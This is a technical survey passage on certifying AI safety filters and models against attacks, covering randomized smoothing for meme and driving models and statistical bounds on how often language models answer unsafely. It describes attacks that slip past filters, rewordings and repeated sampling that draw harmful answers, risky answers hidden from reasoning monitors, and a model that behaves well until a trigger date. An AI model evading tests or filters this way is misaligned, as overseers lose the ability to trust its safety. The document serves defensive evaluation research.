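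In an invented example, noise turns the original text into $a$ 80 percent of the time and into $b$ 20 percent of the time. After the attacker's edit, these probabilities become 40 and 60 percent, so the ratios of new to old are 0.5 and 3. The picture noise has $\sigma = 1$, and the attacker moves the picture a distance of 1. The filter flags 90 percent of noisy copies of the original pair, and it calls a pair unsafe if it flags more than half of the pair's noisy copies.

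| What the attacker changes | Smallest share the filter could still flag |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 61% |
| Text only | 70% |
| Both | 47% |

Both single-input certificates hold, yet the combined attack can get through.

### One equation for pixels and tokens

Hybrid smoothing adds bell-curve noise to the pixels and, with probability $\beta$, replaces each token in the exposed part of the text with a random other token. Let $p$ be the share of noisy pairs that the filter flags, and $r$ the distance the attacker moves the picture. A noisy text $z$ has probability $P(z)$ before the attacker's edit and $P'(z)$ after it, so its ratio is $\gamma(z) = P'(z)/P(z)$. The method first finds the cut-off $t$ at which the pairs with a ratio of $t$ or less make up exactly the share $p$:

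$$\sum_z P(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right) = p.$$

The smallest share that the filter can flag after the attack is then

$$V = \sum_z P'(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)} - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example above, $t$ is about 2.27. The worst filter flags token a whenever the picture noise in the attacked direction is below 2.01, and token b only when it is below 0.22, which gives $V = 0.47$.

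Adding noise to the picture makes the calculation for the text easier. With text alone, many noisy texts have the same ratio, so the total jumps as $t$ rises and usually skips over $p$, and the calculation then has to count a fraction of a tied group. Picture noise breaks these ties, so the left side of the equation rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and exactly one $t$ solves it, which a program can find by repeatedly halving an interval.

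The sum over noisy texts can be computed by grouping them, even though three positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow more than 100 trillion texts. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows, for text alone, that the ratio depends only on how many of the attacked positions differ from the original text and how many differ from the attacker's text. Texts with the same two counts can therefore be grouped, which leaves at most about $d^2$ groups to add up for $d$ attacked tokens. The groups are the same whatever the attacker writes, so there is no need to search through possible attacks.

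The full procedure has three steps:

1. Run the filter on 10,000 noisy pairs and take the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on $p$ at 99 percent confidence.
2. For a given number of attacked tokens $d$ and a distance $r$, solve for $t$ and compute $V$.
3. Find the largest $r$ for which $V$ stays above the decision threshold $\tau$, and repeat for other values of $d$.

The result is a list of picture radii, one for each number of tokens. The equations take less than a second per example, and running the filter takes nearly all the remaining time.

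### A safety filter for memes

Delattre and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-Guard, a model that takes a picture, a text and a written policy and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". They started from the Hateful Memes collection and discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged on their own. They then erased the writing from the pictures with an image-editing model and kept the pictures that LLaVA-Guard classified as safe on their own. From the remaining pairs, they kept those it classified as unsafe, which left 400 examples that were unsafe only in combination. In the main experiment, the attacker can append tokens to the text and change the picture within a limited $\ell_2$ distance.

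| Smoothing | Average picture radius | Average appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

These averages are higher than they would be for all 400 examples, because they cover a subset of 100 for which at least one method certified something. The two numbers in the last row also describe different attacks, since the radius of 3.76 allows for a single appended token. Against three appended tokens and a picture change of 0.5, the method certified 38 percent of examples with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 36 percent with $\sigma = 1$. With five or more appended tokens, it certified almost nothing, even when the picture was nearly unchanged.

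On MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark, just 7.5 percent of 1,680 examples were unsafe only when the inputs were combined. The averages for those examples were similar, at 3.62 tokens and a picture radius of 3.37.

The text guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can replace any word, averaging 0.33 tokens compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Part of this limit comes from language, because changing "love" to "hate" in the caption changes the meme's meaning, and a good filter may have to change its answer. Chen and colleagues marked by hand the words that made 50 dangerous requests harmful. On average, an attacker could change about two tokens before the harmful meaning might disappear.

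Appended text can change the meaning too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". A large radius against appended text may therefore mean that the filter ignores words it should read. When Delattre and colleagues set $\beta = 1$, which replaces every appended token with a random one, the certificates that succeeded covered eight tokens, but only 41 percent of examples had one. (That percentage and the three for other values of $\beta$ are all whole seventeenths, which suggests a very small sample.)

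The appended-text result also depends on knowing where the original text ends, because only the appended tokens receive noise. A deployed filter receives a single string without that boundary marked, so Chen and colleagues kept only the first ten tokens fixed and added noise to everything after them. On the memes, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, accuracy was 94 percent with noise on the appended tokens alone and 34 percent with noise on the whole text.

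### What a threshold of 0.000046 means

The smoothed filter calls a pair unsafe if the share of noisy copies flagged exceeds $\tau = 0.000046$, or about one in 22,000. Ordinary smoothing requires more than half. For a change to the picture alone, the radius is

$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big) = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + 3.91\big).$$

A pair that the filter flags in exactly half of its noisy copies has a radius of zero under a majority vote and $3.91\sigma$ under this rule. The picture-only average of 3.99 must come from the higher noise level, $\sigma = 1$, because with $\sigma = 0.5$ even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only 3.6. Nearly all of that average therefore comes from the low threshold. Chen and colleagues found the same dependence for text, where the average radius fell from 1.64 tokens at this threshold to 0.89 at 0.01 and to zero at 0.1.

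A low threshold makes the filter more likely to block harmful inputs, but also harmless ones. If LLaVA-Guard mistakenly flags one in a thousand noisy copies of a family photograph and its caption, the smoothed filter should block the pair. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by making 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless text prompt in a set. When the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, the 99 percent upper confidence limit on the flagging rate for that prompt was 0.000046. They warn that this does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless inputs in general. Delattre and colleagues reused this number for a different filter that also takes pictures as input.

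The accuracy figures in the appendix to *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* show only how many harmful pairs the filter still catches under noise. They start at 100 percent without noise because the test set consists entirely of pairs that the filter already called unsafe. A filter that called everything unsafe would also get 100 percent on this measure, with an unlimited certified radius. Without a false-alarm rate on ordinary posts, nobody can tell whether the certified filter is usable.

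The low threshold also makes the filter hard to run. An attack inside the certified limits may reduce the flagged share to just above 0.000046. If the filter checks 10,000 noisy copies, there is about a 63 percent chance that it will flag none of them and the attack will pass. Catching the attack 99 percent of the time takes about 100,000 copies. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds on one H100 graphics processor to compute the full list of radii for an example, compared with 156 seconds for picture-only smoothing. A faster variant took 44 seconds but reduced the average picture radius from 2.07 to 1.55. At 44 to 156 seconds per 10,000 copies, checking one post with 100,000 copies would take 7 to 26 minutes.

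The paper tested attacks at the certified limits on 20 examples, and they raised the share of copies labelled safe to an average of 74 percent. The certificate still held because the share labelled unsafe stayed far above the 0.0046 percent threshold. If the system had used a majority vote instead of that threshold, a typical attack would have got through.

### Voting on random pieces of each input

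*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who may change a few elements of each input, such as pixels, video frames or audio samples, by any amount. The method keeps a small random selection of elements from each input and runs the model on them to get a label. It repeats this many times and chooses the most common label. If the attacker changes only a few elements, many selections contain none of them and produce the same label as before.

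Suppose input $i$ has $n_i$ elements, of which the method keeps $k_i$ and the attacker changes $r_i$. The probability that a selection avoids every changed element is

$$O = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

Apart from a small rounding term, the label cannot change if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1 - O),$$

where $p_A$ is the lower limit on the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ the upper limit on the runner-up's. Wang and colleagues also cover attackers who add or delete elements, which turned out to be easier to resist.

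*MMCert* tested its method on recognising emotions in 3.6-second clips of actors speaking, keeping 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio samples. When the attacker could change 8 frames and 8 audio samples, the method certified correct answers for more than 40 percent of clips. An older method, which draws one selection from the pooled inputs, certified none. When the attacker could change 10 of each, *MMCert*'s method also certified none.

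Both zeros occur because the vote used only 100 selections. By the formula, 10 changes in each input require a lead of 93 percentage points, and even a unanimous vote of 100 cannot establish that lead at the chosen confidence. The older method had the same problem at 8 changes. More selections might have certified some clips in both cases. The audio guarantee is still tiny, because 8 samples last less than half a millisecond and any background sound changes nearly every sample.

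*MMCert* also covers road detection from a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. It keeps 9,000 pixels from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. It did better than the pooled method in every setting tested. But the certificate is possible only if $O$ exceeds one half, which limits the attacker to about 30 changed pixels in each image, far fewer than a sticker on the road would cover. Wang and colleagues advise keeping fewer elements from whichever input the attacker can alter more easily.

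Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of subsampling on about 100 of the meme pairs that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe, using text tokens and image patches as elements. LLaVA-Guard flagged only 12 percent of the selections on average when they kept half of each input, and 1.8 percent when they kept 5 percent. They report that no example passed the threshold, which was probably one half. It cannot have been 0.000046, because an average of 12 percent requires some examples to be well above that.

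Lowering the threshold would not have made the typical meme certifiable. To certify a meme against even one changed token, the share of selections flagged has to exceed the chance that a selection contains that token, which is the fraction of tokens kept. The average flagged share was below that fraction at every setting. For example, it was 12 percent when 50 percent of tokens were kept, and 1.8 percent when 5 percent were kept. A meme's cruelty may depend on one word and one part of the picture, and a selection that misses either loses it, whereas an actor's anger shows in most of the frames. Keeping the whole picture and a fifth of the text also certified nothing, as did keeping the whole text and a fifth of the picture.

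The two methods also assume different attackers. An $\ell_2$ change can alter every pixel slightly, so *MMCert* has no untouched selection to rely on. Hybrid smoothing covers very few large changes. With colour values from 0 to 1, its average radius of 3.76 allows at most four pixels to change from black to white.

### Cameras with lidar

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with lidar, a laser sensor that measures the positions of points on nearby surfaces. When the car ahead turns, both readings change together by far more than a noise radius covers. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly certifies robustness to this kind of change. The attacker chooses one number, either the angle of the car ahead or its distance.

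*COMMIT* divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and certifies each step with smoothing. The noise then has to cover only the gap between neighbouring steps. The detector outputs numbers, such as its confidence and the centre, size and angle of a box around the car, so the method uses the median over noisy copies instead of a vote. Let $M_x$ be the largest distance from any camera picture in the range to the nearest picture on the grid, and $M_p$ the same for the lidar points. Each sensor has its own noise level, $\sigma_x$ or $\sigma_p$. Dividing each distance by its noise level gives $a = M_x/\sigma_x$ for the camera and $b = M_p/\sigma_p$ for the lidar, and the guarantee weakens as this combined value grows:

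$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The formula again shows why separate certificates for each sensor do not cover changes to both at once. If each sensor alone could tolerate a value of 1, changing both by that much gives a combined value of 1.41, which is over the limit.

The proof assumes that no picture or lidar scan between two neighbouring steps differs more than those at the two steps themselves. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it. The proof also needs readings of the same scene at every step, which a simulator can supply but a car on a real road cannot, so the certificate applies to scenes tested in advance. A rotation test used 600 steps with 1,000 noisy copies each, or 600,000 noisy inputs per scene.

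Huang and colleagues tested four detectors on 62 rotation scenes and 62 distance scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, using pictures of 64 by 87 pixels. "Detected" means that the confidence provably stays at 0.8 or above, and "located" means that the predicted box and the true box always share at least half of their combined volume.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, turn up to 30° | Located, turn up to 30° | Detected, 10–15 m ahead | Located, 10–15 m ahead |
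|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes detection more robust. The table supports this for CLOCs, the only detector with a certified location over the full ranges. But the camera-only model did better than CLOCs at detecting a turning car. FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, provably detected the car in 55 percent of scenes when its distance varied from 10 to 11 metres, but in none when the range extended to 13 metres or more. How a detector combines its sensors seems to matter as much as how many it has. The guarantee covers only a car ahead. Certifying the stop-or-go model would require repeating the work for pedestrians, who can change in many more ways than by turning or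 moving away.

### Sound

Audio certificates are at an earlier stage, and so is research on the attacks. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, nine involve audio and four target video. For audio, it is also unclear where to add the noise. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier usually adjusts the volume of a recording and converts it into a chart of frequencies over time. The guarantee covers changes to whichever form receives the noise, the waveform or the chart, and a radius certified for one can't be translated directly into a radius for the other.

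Park and colleagues certified a small network that recognises spoken keywords. With noise added to the waveform, it classified about 92 percent of clips correctly with a nonzero certified radius. At the highest noise level, the median certified change was 66 decibels quieter than the recording, or about one two-thousandth of its amplitude. Ordinary background noise is much louder. Accuracy had hardly fallen at this noise level, so adding more noise might have given larger radii. For environmental sounds such as those in ESC-50, the corresponding figures at the same noise level were 66 percent and 73 decibels.

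Routine processing can also change which system the certificate covers. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to a fixed range, as audio software often does, the change that reached the classifier was more than 200 times as large as the added noise. The guarantee still held for the clipping and classifier together, but not for the classifier alone. Park and colleagues also mention earlier certificates for speech transcription and speaker recognition.

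*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) adds noise to the internal vectors that represent sound in models that hold spoken conversations. One version adjusts the noise to each moment of speech, but the smoothing theorem then no longer applies, because the attacker's change also alters the noise. The certified version therefore fixes the noise in advance. It tolerates input changes of about −26 decibels, while the attacks in the paper ranged from −20 to 0 decibels. The certified amplitude is therefore about half that of the weakest attack and a twentieth that of the strongest.

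## Bounding how often a model responds unsafely

A certified radius protects one answer against small changes to one input. It does not limit how often a model answers unsafely in normal use, and for most products that rate matters more. The rate depends on two things. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer nine times and an unsafe one the tenth. Prompts also differ, and some are far more likely than others to draw an unsafe answer. Let $v(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to input $x$ breaks the requirement, according to a fixed judge. If inputs come from a distribution $D$, the overall failure rate is

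$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[v(x)\big].$$

Limits on $v(x)$ can be certain, but limits on $p$ require sampling, because nobody can list every input.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. One run of the model on a partial answer gives the probabilities of all its continuations. BEAVER always works on the most probable item it has not yet settled: it extends a partial answer and sends a finished one to the judge. Let $S$ be the total probability of the finished answers that passed, and $F$ that of the answers that failed. Then

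$$F \le v(x) \le 1 - S,$$

since everything still undecided could go either way.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 70 percent of the time, with "Sure" 20 percent and with something else 10 percent. BEAVER extends "Sorry" and finds that 60 percent of all answers consist of that word alone. The judge passes that answer, so $v(x)$ is at most 40 percent. BEAVER then extends "Sure" and finds that 15 percent of all answers continue from there with a private email address. After three runs of the model, $v(x)$ is therefore known to be between 15 and 40 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order can settle every partial answer above a given probability in fewer runs.

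They tested five open text models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. One requirement was that answers contain no address from a leaked collection of Enron emails, another was that code match no rule of an insecure-code detector, and a third was that a classifier not score the text as toxic. Each test had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. They counted a prompt as risky if $v(x)$ was certainly above 10 percent, and as safe if $v(x)$ was certainly 10 percent or lower.

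| Model | Requirement | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no toxic text | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-4B | no insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. On toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But that method also aimed for certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew. Simply counting the toxic answers would have done much better. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough for at least 78 answers of up to 32 tokens, and if half of them are toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval puts the rate far above 10 percent at any usual confidence level. BEAVER's advantage over counting is that its limits need no confidence level.

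The limits are also wide. At each step, BEAVER keeps only the most probable tokens, up to 99 percent of the total probability, and counts the rest as undecided. If each of 32 tokens lost the full 1 percent, more than a quarter of the probability would stay undecided. On toxicity, the upper and lower limits were on average about 20 to 40 percentage points apart. Limits that far apart can still show that a prompt is dangerous, but they can't support a claim that violations are rarer than one in a thousand. The gap would be wider for longer answers.

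*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also builds a tree of likely answers and computes exact probabilities within it. In one example, each step keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 90 percent, which takes three tokens on average for the model Gemma. After ten steps, the tree may hold only 35 percent of the probability. Even if the tree contains no violations, there could be some in the other 65 percent, which BEAVER would include in its upper limit.

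BEAVER can also check whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning texts from two models and examined those whose drafted code passed the insecure-code detector. The final answer was still certifiably risky for 22 percent of these texts from one model and 49 percent from the other, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

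All these experiments used text alone. The search needs only next-token probabilities, so it would also run on a vision-language model with a fixed image, provided the judge took the image into account. The search would be trivial for the stop-or-go model, because the answer is a single word and one run gives the exact probability of "go". The difficulty for that model comes from the variety of scenes.

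### Looking for rare harmful answers

A search that starts with the most probable answers is slow to find harm in a well-trained model, whose harmful answers are improbable. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) therefore use the model's internal vectors to guide the search. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the vectors for each group, and take the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". The search then favours partial answers that are fairly probable and close to that direction. Whenever the judge flags a partial answer, the method adds that answer's probability to a lower limit on $v(x)$ and stops extending the answer, assuming that later words cannot make it harmless. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds less harm, but the limit remains valid.

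With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the method gave a lower limit of 4 in 10 million on the probability that Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) would answer one dangerous request harmfully. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answer, which gave a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 5.2 percent. The true rate could lie anywhere between these two limits, which differ by a factor of about 100,000. Reducing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to 0.2 lowered the lower limit to about 4 in $10^{19}$.

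A lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Most of these tests flagged answers containing any word from a short forbidden list, even when the word was used harmlessly. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method, which certified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did with the same budget.

Developers who can accept an estimate instead of a limit have a cheaper option. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal vectors to make an unsafe version of it, draw $k$ answers $y_i$ from that version, and correct for the difference:

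$$\hat v(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the answer under the real model, $Q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often as the real model counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger saving from blending Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant. Both methods can miss a kind of harm that the unsafe model rarely produces, and neither guarantees a limit on the resulting error.

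Angell and colleagues also found that a result for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. They had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the target model. One rewording raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19 percent, so even a perfect bound for the original wording would not have applied to the new one.

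### From one prompt to a distribution

To make a claim about many inputs, one first has to define the distribution they come from. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, designed a programming language for this purpose. The user describes possible situations as a graph, whose nodes might be objects on a road or questions in a conversation, and the program draws random pieces of the graph and turns them into prompts. In their test of braking in the rain, each trial has four steps:

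1. Choose at random whether the road ahead is empty or has a barrier across it.
2. Pass the choice to Scenic, a scene-description program, which sets up the scene in the CARLA driving simulator and returns an image.
3. Give the model the image and ask whether the vehicle needs to stop.
4. Compare the words of the reply with the correct answer, which is "yes" if there is a barrier and "no" otherwise.

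This avoids part of the specification problem. Nobody has to define a barrier in terms of pixels, because the program places the barrier in the scene before it draws the picture. But the guarantee covers only what the simulator can draw, as with the image generators that Katz and colleagues used for runways.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran 200 independent trials for each kind of scene and calculated 95 percent Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of correct answers.

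| Scene | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Object recognition | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Object recognition | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

(The sample size may not always have been 200. The paper gives Qwen2-VL's score for right turns in clear weather as 83.2 percent, which would be 166.4 correct answers out of 200. It would be exactly 208 out of 250.)

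Qwen2-VL was wrong in at least 90 percent of right-turn scenes in the rain. The question was whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. The model wrongly answered no, in one published example because of poor visibility. Chaudhary and colleagues describe these answers as unsafe. A car that does not turn can hold up traffic, but this result does not show that the model would cause a collision. Rain probably made the model more cautious in general, which would also explain why its braking score went up.

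The mistakes in the braking test were more dangerous. LLaVA replied that the road was clear when a barrier was clearly visible. But the certified rate counts missed barriers and unnecessary stops together, so it does not bound the number of crashes. Counting them separately would be more useful.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen2-VL from 2024, so their rates provide little evidence about the models available in late 2026. Some newer results also involve images, but for different tasks. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to set abstention thresholds for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL on claims about photographs. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Chat failed on 72 percent of randomly generated scenes inside a car, and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 38 percent. These measured failure rates have no certificate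 and provide no direct evidence about roads.

Chaudhary and colleagues also combined their language with BEAVER to test whether text models reveal private email addresses. BEAVER bounded the probability of a leak for each sampled prompt, and the researchers then used a statistical bound to extend the results to the whole distribution of prompts. On average over ten such tests, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24 percent chance of leaking an address. When they instead drew one answer per prompt, the interval was 1 to 6 percent. The results are compatible because BEAVER analyses the model's raw probabilities, while the sampled answers came from its default settings, which usually make unlikely words even less likely.

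Wadhwa and colleagues similarly claimed, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in their privacy distribution were risky for each of the five models. Like the result for right turns in the rain, this certifies a high failure rate. Certifying a low rate takes many more samples than the few hundred that are enough here.

### How many clean tests a low rate needs

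With no failures in $n$ tests, the Clopper-Pearson limit at confidence $1-\gamma$ is again $U = 1-\gamma^{1/n}$. For large $n$,

$$\gamma^{1/n} = e^{(\ln \gamma)/n} \approx 1 + \frac{\ln\gamma}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U \approx \frac{-\ln\gamma}{n}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, so the limit is about $3/n$. At 99 percent it is about $4.6/n$. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent while keeping the same limit therefore requires $n$ to be only about 1.5 times as large, while lowering the limit tenfold at the same confidence requires $n$ to be ten times as large.

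| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure | Time for the clean tests at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 95 years |

The last row is on the scale of aviation's strictest safety targets. The tests could run on many machines in parallel, but each would still need a new scene and a reliable judgment of whether the response was safe.

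*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives the two sample sizes in the first row and shows how small their margins are. With 299 runs and no failures, the lower limit on the success rate is 99.003 percent, and a single failure reduces it to 98.4 percent. If testers plan for 299 runs, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, they have given the system two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95 percent.

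They also have to decide what counts as a test. In the city where the delivery van drives, a person stands in the lane in 5 percent of scenes, and only those scenes can produce an unsafe "go". If the failure rate over all scenes is one in a thousand, the model may be failing in one of every 50 scenes with a person. Showing that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand scenes with a person takes about 3,000 such scenes, or about 60,000 scenes drawn at random.

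### Why the rate in use can be higher

All these numbers assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose instead that a share $s$ of them belongs to some kind that the tests left out, such as snow, and that the rest match the tests. The model might fail on every input of the new kind, so the most one can say about the rate in use is

$$p_{\text{use}} \le (1-s)\,U + s.$$

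With $U$ at 0.1 percent and snow in 1 percent of scenes, the limit rises to about 1.1 percent, and more tests without snow can barely lower it. A change in the mix of familiar scenes raises the limit less. If no scene is more than $w$ times as likely in use as in testing, the rate is at most $wU$, so doubling the share of rainy scenes can at most double the rate. The test results can't justify the value of $s$ or $w$, so someone has to justify it with other evidence.

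An attacker will choose inputs that make failures likely. When the in-car study searched for difficult scenes instead of drawing them at random, the failure rate rose from 72 to 88 percent for GPT-5-Chat and from 38 to 60 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Attackers can also repeat a request. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When it chose words at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74 percent harmfully at least once. A failure rate certified on a collection of known attacks applies only to attacks drawn from that collection, and a real attacker can invent a new one.

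Judge errors matter more when unsafe answers are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for both missed violations and false alarms, as a smoothing vote also requires. Suppose a judge flags 2 percent of all answers and misses 30 percent of the unsafe ones. If it also flags 1.5 percent of the safe answers, the true rate of unsafe answers is 0.7 percent. If it flags only 1 percent of them, the true rate is 1.4 percent, so an error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can double the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a statistical test that allows for judge errors, but finds that the test performs much worse when testers must estimate the judge's error rates than when they know them exactly.

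To estimate those error rates, people have to label a set of answers by hand, but a system that rarely fails provides few unsafe answers to label. Testers may have to get unsafe answers from other models or from deliberate attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if these answers differ from those in the real test, the correction can be biased in a way its own diagnostic checks would not detect.

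Updates create another problem, because the evidence applies only to the version tested. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. If a company tests 20 equally bad versions on fresh samples and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The company could try to reuse an old result by showing that the new version rarely answers differently, since the new failure rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. But showing that the versions disagree on fewer than one input in a thousand also takes about 3,000 comparisons. These comparisons do not require judging the answers, but they still require running the model.

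A model might also behave well only while people are testing it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests with earlier dates would reveal this. In the formula for $p_{\text{use}}$, every input after the trigger date belongs to the missing kind, so $s$ rises to 1 on that date and the limit becomes useless. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising here than sampling, but the experiments used transformers with only one to four layers.

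### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Since three billion tests are rarely practical, some researchers extrapolate from smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can come close to causing a failure without causing one. For each test prompt they measure $v$, the probability of the harmful output, and convert it to a score:

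$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln v).$$

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b,$$

where $1/n$ is the share of prompts that score at least $\psi$. If the line continues, it predicts the worst prompt among many more than they tested.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, ten have a probability $v$ of at least one in a million of producing the harmful output, and one of those ten has a $v$ of at least one in a thousand. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln v$ halves from 13.8 to 6.9. If the straight line continues, $-\ln v$ halves again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the harmful output about 3 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18 percent. A developer who saw no failures in the test would still have reason to expect some after release.

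Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than judging whole answers.

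These forecasts are useful for planning, but they are not certificates. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, whereas a valid 95 percent upper limit may be too low at most 5 percent of the time. The theory behind the method suggests that the highest scores will often approach a straight line, but it does not establish how large a sample this requires. The longest forecasts went three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so forecasting for billions of prompts from a thousand would go much further than the evidence covers. Jones and colleagues also did not study how the forecasts perform when the prompts in use differ from those in the test.

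Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case from estimates of how often whole answers were harmful, rather than from the probability of one sentence. Their forecasts for unseen requests were accurate, but they had randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests between the test and the forecast, so the test would have included other rewordings of nearly every "unseen" request.

The method did worse on more natural data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

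Their analysis divides the error into several parts. One is random noise, which remains even if the scores follow a perfect line. Another arises when the scores curve away from the line. The most serious arises when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million can make a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can predict the failure.

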